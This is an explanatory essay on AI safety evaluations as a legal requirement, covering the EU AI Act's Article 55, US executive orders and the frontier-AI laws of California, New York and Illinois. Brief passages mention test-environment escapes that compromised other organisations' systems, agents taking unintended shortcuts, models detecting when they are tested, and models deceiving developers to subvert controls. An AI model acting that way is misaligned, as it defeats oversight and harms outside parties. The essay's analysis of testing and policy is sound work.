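# Standardised and reliable evaluation of AI systems as a legal requirement

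## What is an AI safety evaluation, and which models does the law mean?

An AI safety evaluation is a planned test of what an artificial intelligence (AI) model or system can do, or tends to do, under stated conditions. It is meant to find out whether the model could contribute to serious harm. Companies that develop large AI models test their own products, and government institutes and private testing organisations run other evaluations. These tests are needed because a model's abilities emerge from training on huge collections of text, images and computer code, rather than from developers writing them in one at a time. Developers therefore learn what a new model can do, including what it could do for a criminal, largely by trying it out.

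Legislators have begun to make this practice a legal requirement. The main example is the European Union's AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. According to the European Commission's summary, Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools. A provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name.

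The terms for AI evaluation are less settled than one would expect for a legal duty. In August 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology was still asking the public how to define testing, evaluation, validation and verification for AI (*The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, 2026).

Usage of the word "benchmark" also varies. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formed by nine governments and the European Union, has a joint guide for outside testers, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guide uses "evaluation" for a single set of tasks, and notes in a footnote that others call this a benchmark and keep "evaluation" for the whole activity. The wider use is more convenient. Under it, an evaluation is the whole planned test, and a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which evaluators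 may use as part of the test.

### How evaluators build a test

Suppose a developer worries that its next model could help somebody make a biological weapon. Evaluators can't test this directly, so they begin with a threat scenario that describes who the person is, what that person already knows or could look up without the model, and where the attempt would probably fail. The person might be a science graduate whose experiments keep going wrong and who has no expert to ask. The model's ability to work out why a laboratory procedure failed would then matter a good deal. The International Network calls such an ability the measurement construct, and advises evaluators to define it before testing and to write down what the definition leaves out.

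The next step is to set a task that a model can attempt and a grader can mark. In this example, the model could read a few hundred descriptions of harmless experiments that went wrong and answer a question about the likely cause of each failure.

To run the model on the tasks, evaluators need a harness, the software that gives the model instructions, tools, memory and a set amount of computing power. The harness affects the result. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, point out that small details of a prompt's layout, even its spacing, can shift a score considerably. They also describe tasks whose instructions omit a file path that the grader later expects. A model may fail such a task only because it guessed the wrong path, even if it has the ability being tested.

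Evaluators must also decide how much effort to put into elicitation, the technical work of bringing out what a model can do, for example by rewording instructions or allowing more computing per answer. Someone who adjusts the prompts until the score on a set of questions goes up has partly fitted the prompts to those questions. The International Network therefore recommends splitting the questions into separate sets: two to five questions for first experiments, some 70–80% for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final result. The percentages are a rule of thumb, and a very large benchmark would need a smaller share for tuning.

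An evaluation also needs a scoring rule. A computer program can mark multiple-choice answers. For free text, evaluators use human experts or a second AI model with a marking guide, and they should check a sample of the second model's marks against human ones. They also have to choose how to combine repeated attempts, which can change the score considerably. A model that solves a problem on one try in ten has an average score of 10%. If it gets ten independent tries and one success is enough, the expected score is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Evaluators should report the figure that fits the threat scenario, which is 65% if an attacker can make ten attempts and easily check each answer, and 10% if the attacker can make only one.

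Finally, somebody compares the score with a threshold, a level at which a law or the developer's own policy requires action. The developer may then release the model, hold it back, add safeguards or test further. The score is only one input to that decision, because it does not measure risk. Article 3 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's online edition, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and a score on laboratory questions gives neither. El Filali and Bedar usefully distinguish risk assessment, which considers in advance which harms are possible and how much of them is acceptable, from evaluation, which tests by experiment whether particular failures occur and how often. If the scenario in the first step was wrong, even a very precise score will not make the decision sound.

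### The main kinds of evaluation

Question benchmarks are the simplest kind of evaluation. The model answers a fixed list of questions by picking an option or writing free text, and the result is usually a percentage that can be compared with the scores of other models or human experts. The score is evidence about the model's knowledge and reasoning on exam-style questions.

Agent tasks come closer to actual work. Evaluators give the model a goal and tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and let it work over many steps in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment. They measure how often the model succeeds and log everything it does. The log can matter as much as the success rate, since the model may have reached the goal by a shortcut that the task's designers didn't intend.

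In adversarial testing, also known as red teaming, testers act as attackers. They try to bypass a model's safeguards through persuasion or trickery, or to provoke harmful behaviour in some other way. They record the weaknesses they find and the methods that exposed them, which a developer can use to repair the safeguards.

An uplift study measures how much a model helps people do a task. One group attempts the task with the model and another attempts it with, for example, only an internet search. The uplift is the difference between their results. Of all these methods, this one most directly addresses concerns such as biological risk, where the question is how much further a person would get with the model's help.

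Propensity tests estimate how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, such as deceiving its user, when it could also behave differently. They measure how often it does so in the circumstances tested.

These methods complement each other. A developer might screen a model with question benchmarks and commission an uplift study only if the scores are high. Shared official guidance is much more developed for some methods than for others. The International Network's guide covers automatically graded question tests but not red teaming, uplift studies or propensity tests, though it refers readers elsewhere for some of these. According to the guide, much of its advice also suits agent tasks.

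### Models and systems, capability and propensity, evaluations and audits

A model is a component that becomes a system when someone adds other parts, including at least a user interface. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that contains GPT models. According to the European Commission, AI agents (programs that take actions on a user's behalf) typically contain a general-purpose model and count as systems under the Act. The distinction matters for testing because one model can be used in thousands of products, each with its own instructions, tools and filters. Testing the model is not enough to determine how each product will behave, and testing one well-filtered product can understate what the model would do for someone who uses it without the filters.

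A model's capability is what it can do when evaluators try to draw out its best performance, and its propensity is what it tends to do in ordinary use. A model that knows a lot about virology but declines to discuss it has the capability to help, but a low propensity to do so in ordinary use. If evaluators leave the refusals in place, they measure the strength of the model's safeguards as well as its knowledge. The International Network therefore asks evaluators to record whether safeguards were on or off, and why.

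Unlike an evaluation, which examines a model, an audit checks whether the developer did what the law or its own policy says. An auditor could truthfully report that a company ran every test it had promised, even if the tests were poor. An evaluation could also reveal a dangerous ability in a model whose developer had followed every rule. El Filali and Bedar still treat an evaluation's tests, thresholds and grading rules as part of the evidence that auditors need.

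### "High-risk" systems and models "with systemic risk"

The phrase "high-risk models" combines two categories that the AI Act keeps separate. The Act calls certain systems "high-risk" depending on their use. Under Article 6, in the European Commission's online edition, a system can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, or is itself such a product, and the product must pass an outside conformity assessment before sale. A system can also be high-risk if it serves a use listed in an annex to the Act, which covers eight sensitive areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. There are exceptions, such as for a system that only performs a narrow procedural task, but a listed system that profiles people always counts as high-risk.

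The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* starts from the purpose that the provider specifies for a system. A small, simple program that ranks job applicants can therefore be high-risk, while a far more capable general model does not become high-risk because of its abilities alone.

The Act deals with those abilities through another category, the general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and others can build it into many products. As a rough guide, the European Commission looks for a model that was trained with more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication) and can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission's consolidated text of Article 51 sets out two ways for such a model to be classed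 as having systemic risk.

One way for a model to qualify is to have "high impact capabilities", which the Commission explains as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would take over 300 years to do that much computation, and ten thousand such chips running continuously would take about twelve days. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of exceeding the threshold, or of learning that the model will exceed it. The provider may contest the presumption with evidence that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but the duties apply as soon as the threshold is exceeded and lapse only if the Commission accepts the argument. Evidence of good safeguards will generally not help, because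 safeguards reduce a model's risk without changing its classification.

The Commission can also designate a model as part of the category, on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*, a law firm's copy of the relevant annex, begins with the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the quality or size of the training data and the amount of training computation. In the Commission's reading, autonomy and the use of tools can also be decisive. Designation allows the Commission to include a model that became very capable with less computation.

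The Commission treats all versions that the same provider derives from one large initial training run as the same model, even if their names differ. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so a version released today may still fall within that grace period if it comes from an older training run. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself only if the change is significant. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the original training computation.

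One product can involve both categories. If a company builds a hiring tool on a model with systemic risk, the model's provider must evaluate the model under Article 55, and the company must meet the separate requirements for high-risk systems. What follows is mainly about the duty to evaluate models with systemic risk.

### Reliable, valid and standardised

A test is reliable if repeating it under the same conditions gives the same result, and valid if it measures what people take it to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads four kilograms too low is reliable, since a person who steps on it repeatedly gets the same figure each time, but it is not valid, because that figure is not the person's weight.

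The faulty scale still ranks the members of a household correctly and shows who has gained weight. It fails when the figure itself matters, such as when a doctor sets a dose by body weight. Laws and company policies that rely on thresholds also depend on the figure itself, so a benchmark that ranks ten models correctly may still be a poor basis for deciding which of them is dangerous.

An evaluation is standardised when everyone follows the same written procedure. If two clinics both weigh patients without shoes, before breakfast and on a hard floor, their figures can be compared. The procedure does not correct a faulty scale, though. If every clinic buys the same scale and it is off by four kilograms, their figures will agree but will all be wrong by that amount.

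Treating every AI model identically can itself distort the result. The International Network holds that evaluators should always score models the same way but need not give them the same prompts. A prompt that suits one model may fail to reveal the abilities of another, so evaluators may have to prompt models differently to learn what each can do at its best.

The AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations is convenient for regulators because providers can estimate training computation before a large training run begins, using methods the Commission has published. But computation is only an indirect measure of dangerous ability, so legislators let providers rebut the presumption that a model above the threshold has high-impact capabilities, and let the Commission designate models below it. Evaluations are supposed to measure the abilities themselves. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice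 for general-purpose models requires evaluations to show validity and reproducibility, but the shared methods are still new. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, published in January 2026 by the American standards institute NIST, described consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

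## Why do policy documents ask for standardised and reliable evaluations?

On 30 October 2023, US President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110*, which gave federal agencies instructions on AI. Its first principle was that AI must be safe and secure, and that this requires "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations of AI systems".

The order applied to "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general models that do well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, for instance by making it substantially easier for non-experts to make a biological weapon. It gave no way to measure "substantially". Instead, until the Commerce Department set better conditions, the duty to report covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the AI Act's figure, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

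Developers of such models had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the model's parameters against theft, and the results of their red-team tests. The tests were meant to follow guidance from NIST, but NIST had 270 days to write it, while the Commerce Department had 90 days to introduce the reporting requirement. Until the guidance was ready, a company had to report the results of any tests it had already run on biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication, so how many results it reported depended on how much it had tested.

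President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as the White House confirmed to Congress in *House Document 119-28* (2025). The demand for common tests continued. The EU's AI Act asks for standardised protocols, and in June 2026 Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which told several agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process for the cyber capabilities of AI models. The agencies must also set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers take part voluntarily, and the new order says it must not be read as authorising a licensing requirement. Trump's administration boasts of cutting AI regulation, but it still wanted an agreed way to measure this one danger.

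Policy documents ask for standardised and reliable evaluations for several reasons. Some of these reasons justify giving every model the same test, while others justify only common rules for how developers report the tests they choose.

### Reasons for common reporting

Governments depend on developers for most of the evidence about new models. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review guided by over 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out that developers know what safety problems arose in training and how a model did in internal tests, but keep much of this undisclosed. Outsiders can't easily rebuild a leading model to check, because that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The computer scientist Thorsten Holz gives a recent example in *Who checks what AI can do?*, a piece for *Science*. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that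 research models had reached beyond their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz credits the companies for reporting this, but notes that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified it.

*AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) objects to developers evaluating their own systems. This objection is a strong argument for access and disclosure, but a weak one for identical tests. If a developer runs a standard test in private and announces the score, the government still depends just as much on the developer. It needs a record full enough for somebody else to repeat the test, including the model version, the prompts, the harness and the amount of computing. Two developers could run quite different tests and both supply such a record.

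Another worry is that developers will pick tests that make their models look good. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, observes that providers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nothing compels them to disclose that these are decisions. They also have a motive to stop early. Bengio and colleagues note that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival.

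Selective reporting can be very misleading even when every test is run honestly. Suppose a test has a one-in-five chance of missing a dangerous ability that a model has. A developer who runs five independent tests of this kind and publishes only the most reassuring result has about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of being able to publish one that missed the ability.

A compulsory test would remove the developer's choice of test, but developers could then train their models to do well on it. Requiring developers to name their tests in advance and report every result would also stop the selection in this example, while leaving them free to choose tests that suit the model. Martino Lena wants a public taxonomy of such choices, which would make them visible without prescribing any. Neither the reporting rule nor the taxonomy would stop a developer from choosing an easy test at the outset, because that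 requires someone with the power to reject the choice.

Companies also want standards, because they would like to know what a regulator will accept before they spend money on testing. Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least Resistance*, describes a compliance team that can write its first report under the EU's Code of Practice for Europe alone or in a form that regulators elsewhere can also use. Christoph argues that companies worldwide will adopt the European requirements if that costs less than satisfying each country separately, and that evaluators in one country must therefore be able to produce results that regulators in another can interpret. According to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British institute models to test but objected that its methods and those of its American counterpart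 were not standardised.

It is reasonable to want a law to be predictable, but predictability has little to do with safety, because a bad test is also predictable if everybody knows about it in advance. A list of acceptable methods, with a common format for the results, would give companies most of the predictability they need, with less risk of locking in immature methods than a single compulsory test.

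### Reasons for the same test

Evaluators can only tell whether one model is more dangerous than another, or than its predecessor, if they give both the same tasks and score them in the same way. Companies also rely on such comparisons. Bengio and colleagues report that some developers define the risk they will tolerate as marginal risk, which is the risk a new model adds to that already posed by existing models and other technologies. A developer may argue, for example, that its model adds little risk because a competitor's model can already do the same things. Nobody can check that argument if each company has used its own test.

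Comparisons over time are harder, because a benchmark no longer distinguishes between models once most of them score near the maximum. Evaluators then have to replace it with a harder one, even if a government wants the same test every year. They can connect the old results to the new ones only by running some older models on the new tasks as well.

A ranking helps a regulator check claims about marginal risk and spot a result that seems unusual, but it can't settle whether any of the models is too dangerous to release.

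The case for a common test is strongest where a rule contains a threshold. Imagine a policy that requires extra safeguards once a model raises novices' success rate at some laboratory task by 20 percentage points. In an uplift study, 45% of the people with the model succeed, against 30% of those with an internet search and 15% of those with only textbooks. The uplift is 15 points compared with the internet group, which is below the threshold, but 30 points compared with the textbook group, which would trigger the safeguards. Unless the policy specifies the comparison group, the tasks and how much help the model gets from its harness, the same model could fall on either side of the threshold.

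*Executive Order 14110* defined dangerous models by their performance but could identify them only by a count of operations. *Executive Order 14409* avoids this weakness by having the same agencies develop the benchmark and set the threshold. However, the benchmark is secret, so outsiders can't check whether it is any good. A Tech Policy Press article, *AI systems are getting more powerful*, therefore calls on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government's AI testing body, to publish a tier of evaluations alongside the classified ones. Some secrecy is still sensible, because developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen, and a detailed test of hacking ability could help people learn to hack.

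Evaluators can give every model the same test but adapt the prompts to each one, as the International Network advises. If the scores are compared with a threshold, however, evaluators would also have to set how much effort goes into adapting the prompts, or the developer who tries least will get the lowest score.

### Biological risk under the AI Act

In *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (October 2026), researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and their co-authors found that the current requirements leave providers considerable discretion over how they evaluate biological risks, document them and communicate them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. As a result, methods, baselines and reporting formats differ across providers, which makes their biological-risk evaluations difficult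 to compare.

For example, an official at the AI Office might receive reports from two providers. One states that its model beat most of a group of virologists on a troubleshooting quiz. The other states that novices using its model did slightly better in an uplift study than novices using an internet search, and concludes that the model stays below the company's threshold. The official can't tell which model is more dangerous, because the quiz included no novices, the study included no experts, and the second provider set the threshold itself.

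GovAI identifies two further difficulties. Evaluations have mostly covered a model's standard release, and have covered trusted access programmes less consistently. In these programmes, a developer gives selected users access on special terms that can change the biological risk. The AI Office also has limited information about how providers monitor, escalate and respond to worrying findings before or after release.

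The report makes nine recommendations, and gives priority to five:

- evaluate the biological risks of trusted access;
- set up processes for monitoring, escalation and incident reporting after release;
- report how well safeguards work and how well they withstand attempts at biological misuse;
- link each capability threshold to a named response;
- report biological uplift in a standardised format.

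Only the last of these deals directly with comparability, and it would introduce a common format, not a common experiment. That would be an improvement, since readers could at least see that two studies had different comparison groups. They still could not convert a 15-point uplift over internet users into an uplift over textbook readers. For the figures to be comparable, the AI Office would also have to prescribe the comparison group. GovAI acknowledges that some of its recommendations depend on new guidance from the Office or a revised Code, while providers could adopt others now.

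The AI Office has also begun to buy tests of its own. SecureBio (2026), which develops biological evaluations, announced in February that the Office had chosen it to develop tests of biological threats, as part of a consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI. If the Office ran those tests on every provider's model, it would get comparable results without requiring providers to make their own tests identical. GovAI belongs to the same consortium, so it has some stake in the demand for better biological evaluations, but anyone can check its description of the problem by comparing two providers' reports.

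### The evidence dilemma

Legislators are asking for standard tests before researchers have agreed on good ones. Bengio and colleagues describe the underlying problem as an "evidence dilemma", in which AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. A government may entrench measures that don't work if it acts early, or leave society exposed to serious harm if it waits for conclusive evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the dilemma in nearly the same terms. Scott Singer and Stephen Clare worked on both reports, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

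The dilemma is more severe if dangerous abilities appear suddenly. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned that a sudden leap could make it too late to reduce a risk. By contrast, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that capabilities do not usually jump if the inputs to AI development grow steadily, so a developer can put off work on some risks until the relevant abilities are closer and easier to study. But DeepMind rejects waiting for conclusive evidence where the possible harm is severe. Regular testing should give some warning if DeepMind's view of progress is right, but if abilities arrive in leaps, a model could pass one round of tests comfortably and be dangerous by the next.

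*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that a lack of evidence does not justify inaction. Early researchers on global warming and the ozone layer predicted damage before anyone had detected it, and their predictions led people to look for it. By the same reasoning, governments should shape the AI field so that people look for risks.

A duty to evaluate commits a government, at a fairly modest cost, to finding out about a danger before deciding how to respond. Singer and colleagues defend California's law SB 53 on these grounds. The law trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the supporting evidence, and gives public bodies power to verify the companies' claims. This approach goes back to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). If the fears prove exaggerated, the main loss is the expense of testing and paperwork.

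The argument assumes that the tests would reveal the danger. Bengio and colleagues report that evaluations before release often fail to predict how models behave in actual use, a problem they call the "evaluation gap". An official test that misses a danger could be worse than no test, because a clean result gives a government less reason to act.

The dilemma has already eased for cyberattacks because, as Singer and colleagues point out, models have now found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to databases. Nobody wants to wait for that kind of evidence about biological weapons, so governments have to rely on tests for longer.

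### Crash tests and drug trials

Supporters of mandatory evaluation often compare it with the testing of cars or medicines. *LLMs on Lockdown* (Jordamøn, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, likened a proposed scheme for AI models to the US Food and Drug Administration's approval of drugs. Under such a scheme, developers could release advanced models only after safety testing. *Executive Order 14409*, which followed within weeks, did not create one.

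Crash tests are a precedent for identical testing, while drug trials are a precedent for common rules on design and reporting. In a crash test, a laboratory drives every car into the same type of barrier at the same speed, with instrumented dummies in the seats. Drug trials vary far more, as each has its own patients, outcome and comparison treatment. Regulators mostly standardise the procedure for trials, such as stating the main outcome in advance and reporting side effects.

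An uplift study is designed much like a drug trial, but a drug trial can measure the outcome that matters, such as whether patients recover. Evaluators instead have to argue that success at harmless tasks predicts success at the harmful one. Crash-test researchers also rely on a substitute, but they can use decades of real accidents to check what a dummy's readings mean for a human body. AI evaluators have very little such data. Bengio and colleagues contrast AI with mature safety-critical industries, where systems often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds, and conclude that computer scientists can't yet give comparable assurances about harmful behaviour.

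Cars and drugs also have a limited range of uses. A regulator approves a medicine for particular conditions and doses, whereas people will use a general-purpose model in ways that no tester thought of. Some of them will be attackers looking for weaknesses the test missed, a problem that doesn't arise in a car crash test. The developer may also give the model new tools after the test, which is rather like adding an ingredient to a drug after its approval.

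Some models can also detect when they are being tested, as some Volkswagen diesel cars did. The company fitted them with software that recognised official emissions tests and cut emissions during them. The tests were standardised and repeatable, but for years their results misled regulators about what the cars emitted on the road.

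## Which laws require evaluations, and how much do they specify?

The emissions rules that Volkswagen evaded prescribed the test. A laboratory ran each car on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds, and the car's exhaust had to stay below a numerical limit for each pollutant. AI laws are much less specific. None of the laws in the table specifies a benchmark or a pass mark for a general-purpose model, and the American ones largely let developers write their own testing requirements.

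| Law | Who must test? | For what? | By what method? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (since August 2025) | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Systemic risks | "Standardised" protocols and tools, including adversarial testing | The AI Office |
| EU AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Providers of high-risk systems | Consistent performance, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | Metrics and thresholds that the provider sets in advance | The provider itself for most listed uses; an outside body for regulated products |
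| California, SB 53 (since January 2026) | Large developers, as far as their own published framework commits them | Catastrophic risks | Whatever the framework promises | State officials |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | As in California | As in California | State officials |
| Illinois, SB 315 (framework and audits from January 2028) | As in California | As in California | As in California | An independent auditor every year, and state officials |
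| South Korea, framework act, Article 30 (since January 2026) | Companies offering high-impact AI, which must make an effort | Safety and reliability | Verification or certification | A certifier, if the company uses one |

### Article 55, phrase by phrase

The EU's duty to evaluate comes from a single clause, Article 55(1)(a) of the AI Act. As El Filali and Bedar quote it, the clause obliges providers to evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing to identify and mitigate systemic risks.

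The clause "perform model evaluation" requires the provider to test the model itself, so results from one well-filtered product built on it are not enough. The Act does not define model evaluation, and the clause sets no deadline. One of the Act's recitals (explanatory paragraphs that guide interpretation but create no duties) mentions evaluation before the model first goes on the market and allows testing by the provider's own staff or by independent outsiders.

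"Standardised" is the hardest word to interpret. If it means that a recognised standards body has adopted the protocol, providers have had no such protocol to follow since August 2025. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) report in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that no harmonised standard for general-purpose models exists yet. If it only means that a provider applies the same written procedure to all its own models, every provider could have a different procedure, and the AI Office still couldn't compare their results. The word could also mean that evaluators in different organisations commonly use the protocol.

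The rest of the Act fits this last meaning best, though a court might read the clause differently. Article 55(2) treats harmonised standards as one way of showing compliance, which would be odd if Article 55(1) had already made them compulsory. An annex on documentation calls for results based on available public protocols and tools, or otherwise on different methods. The drafters evidently expected providers to use shared public tests where they exist and something else where they don't.

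"Reflecting the state of the art" means that the duty changes as the field does. Tests that were acceptable in 2025 may be too weak in 2026, without any change to the law. This suits a field where benchmarks quickly become outdated, but it conflicts with the requirement that tests be "standardised". A well-known question benchmark may be standardised but out of date, while an agent test that a provider finished building last month may be the best available even though nobody else has used it. The clause gives no rule for choosing between them, so a cautious provider would run both.

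Adversarial testing is the only method named in the clause. It has no natural end, because testers who find nothing in two weeks might have found something in the third. One provider could hire three testers for a week and another could hire thirty for two months, with or without giving them a version of the model that lacks its usual safeguards, and both could claim to have complied. Providers must at least document the testing, so the AI Office has a record from which to judge their effort.

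The tests must target systemic risks, which the Act defines broadly to include foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, if the harm can spread at scale. Article 55 does not list the abilities that providers should test for or set a score above which they must hold a model back. The article's next point requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so they can't ignore a bad result, but it doesn't specify how much mitigation is enough.

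El Filali and Bedar consider this restraint deliberate. Evaluation is technical, changes quickly and depends on how a system is built, so detailed rules would soon be obsolete. In their view, the drawback is that providers have to define the duty themselves while the methods are still in dispute. The argument is a good reason to keep benchmarks out of a statute, but a weaker reason for failing to settle questions that won't go out of date, such as whether testing must finish before release, or whether a provider must disclose tests it started and abandoned.

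The EU's Code of Practice fills in much of the detail, including criteria for a rigorous evaluation. But as Schwab and colleagues point out, it binds only the companies that sign it. A provider that doesn't sign has to show the Commission that it meets the duty in another adequate way, and a small or new provider may find that harder than following the Code.

### Testing high-risk systems

The AI Act is more exact about testing high-risk systems, such as a program that ranks job applicants. Article 9 requires the provider to define metrics and probabilistic thresholds that suit the system's purpose, and then to test the system against them before it goes on the market. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the provider must declare the accuracy figures in the instructions for use. El Filali and Bedar add that Article 17, which requires a quality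 management system, implies repeatable evaluation.

The provider of the hiring program might decide in advance that the program may wrongly reject at most 5% of qualified applicants, and that the rates for men and women may differ by at most one percentage point. If the test shows 4% for men and 7% for women, the program exceeds the second limit and, depending on the mix of applicants, perhaps the first. The provider can't then switch to a more favourable measure without departing from the metrics it had set. Article 55 doesn't require providers of general-purpose models to set metrics in advance.

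The provider still chooses the figures, and could have set the limit at 10%. But an official or a customer can at least judge whether 10% is reasonable for a hiring program, because its purpose is known. That is much harder for a general-purpose model, which has no single purpose. This is probably the best explanation for why the Act requires thresholds for the hiring program but not for the general-purpose model.

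The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the duties on providers of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. The postponement does not affect Article 55, so the vaguer of the Act's two testing duties is the only one that applies for now.

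### Three American states

California, New York and Illinois regulate developers through documents that the developers write about themselves. Illinois was the third state to adopt the same core template, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's bill in December 2025 with amendments that brought it closer to California's (Gluck, *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, 2026).

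The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state senate passed, covers "frontier models", those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. The main duties fall on "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue, together with that of affiliated companies, exceeds $500 million. These companies must publish a frontier AI framework, a document describing how they approach ten matters, including setting and assessing thresholds for dangerous capabilities and using third parties to assess risks.

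The risks in question are narrower than the EU's. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
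- evaded the control of its developer or user.

This gives a developer a much clearer idea of what to look for than the term "systemic risks" does. On method, the act only requires a company to describe in its framework how it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice. A company could meet this requirement by explaining that it found few standards worth using.

The act does not directly order developers to run tests. It requires each developer to write, publish and comply with a framework, so any testing the developer promises in it becomes a legal obligation. For example, a company that promises an uplift study with 300 participants before every major release breaks the law if it makes such a release after recruiting only 200, while a company that promises a review by its own experts can comply by holding a meeting and writing a memo. This gives companies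 a reason to promise less, although a company that promises little may look bad beside its competitors.

A developer may also change its framework without anyone's permission, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer that finds its uplift studies too slow could therefore replace them with a quicker evaluation, as long as it explains why.

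The act's reporting duties give large developers some incentive to do more than minimal assessments. Before or when it releases a new frontier model, a large developer must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that had done almost no assessment would have to publish a nearly empty summary, and the act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The developer must also regularly send the state's emergency management agency summaries of any assessments of risks from its internal use of models, so officials may learn of a danger before a model is released. Smaller developers of frontier models must publish basic facts about each model, but no summary of assessments.

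The act's system for urgent incident reports mostly excludes findings from tests. A developer has 72 hours to report a model that deceives it to subvert its controls, if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The rule exempts deception in an evaluation designed to provoke it. The exception is sensible because developers would otherwise have a reason not to look for deception, but it means the public may first learn of such a result from the developer's own summary.

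California chose disclosure in SB 53 after a stricter bill, SB 1047, was vetoed. SB 1047 would have required annual audits by independent assessors, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. SB 53 dropped the audits and removed requirements to disclose testing. The text of SB 53 in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) states that the legislature intends to create more transparency and that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care.

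*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, argues that regulation should start with mandated transparency because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. As with Article 55, this is a reason to leave the choice of test open, but a law could do that and still require every large developer to test for the three dangers that Illinois lists. Much now depends on how officials apply the laws. In a Carnegie Endowment report meant to guide California's officials, Ziosi and colleagues write that the state still has to decide how detailed a framework must be. If officials accept short, general frameworks, SB 53 will create hardly any duty to test.

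### Auditors in Illinois and California

The main addition in Illinois's SB 315 is a yearly independent audit. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the act on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. It takes effect in January 2027, and the audits start in January 2028. California and New York only require a large developer to describe how it uses third parties, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls a self-described policy commitment.

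The auditor in Illinois checks whether the company has substantially complied with the act, and therefore with its own framework. In the example above, the first company's auditor would ask for the records of the uplift study and count the participants, while the second company's auditor would ask for the minutes of the meeting. Neither auditor has to test the model or judge how good the promised tests are, though they may recommend better compliance procedures in the audit report.

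The act requires the company to give the auditor all materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what it has published, though the company may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no copies. The auditor describes any material departures from the act and assesses the company's internal controls in detail. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. These requirements would make it hard for a company to hide that it had run fewer tests than it promised.

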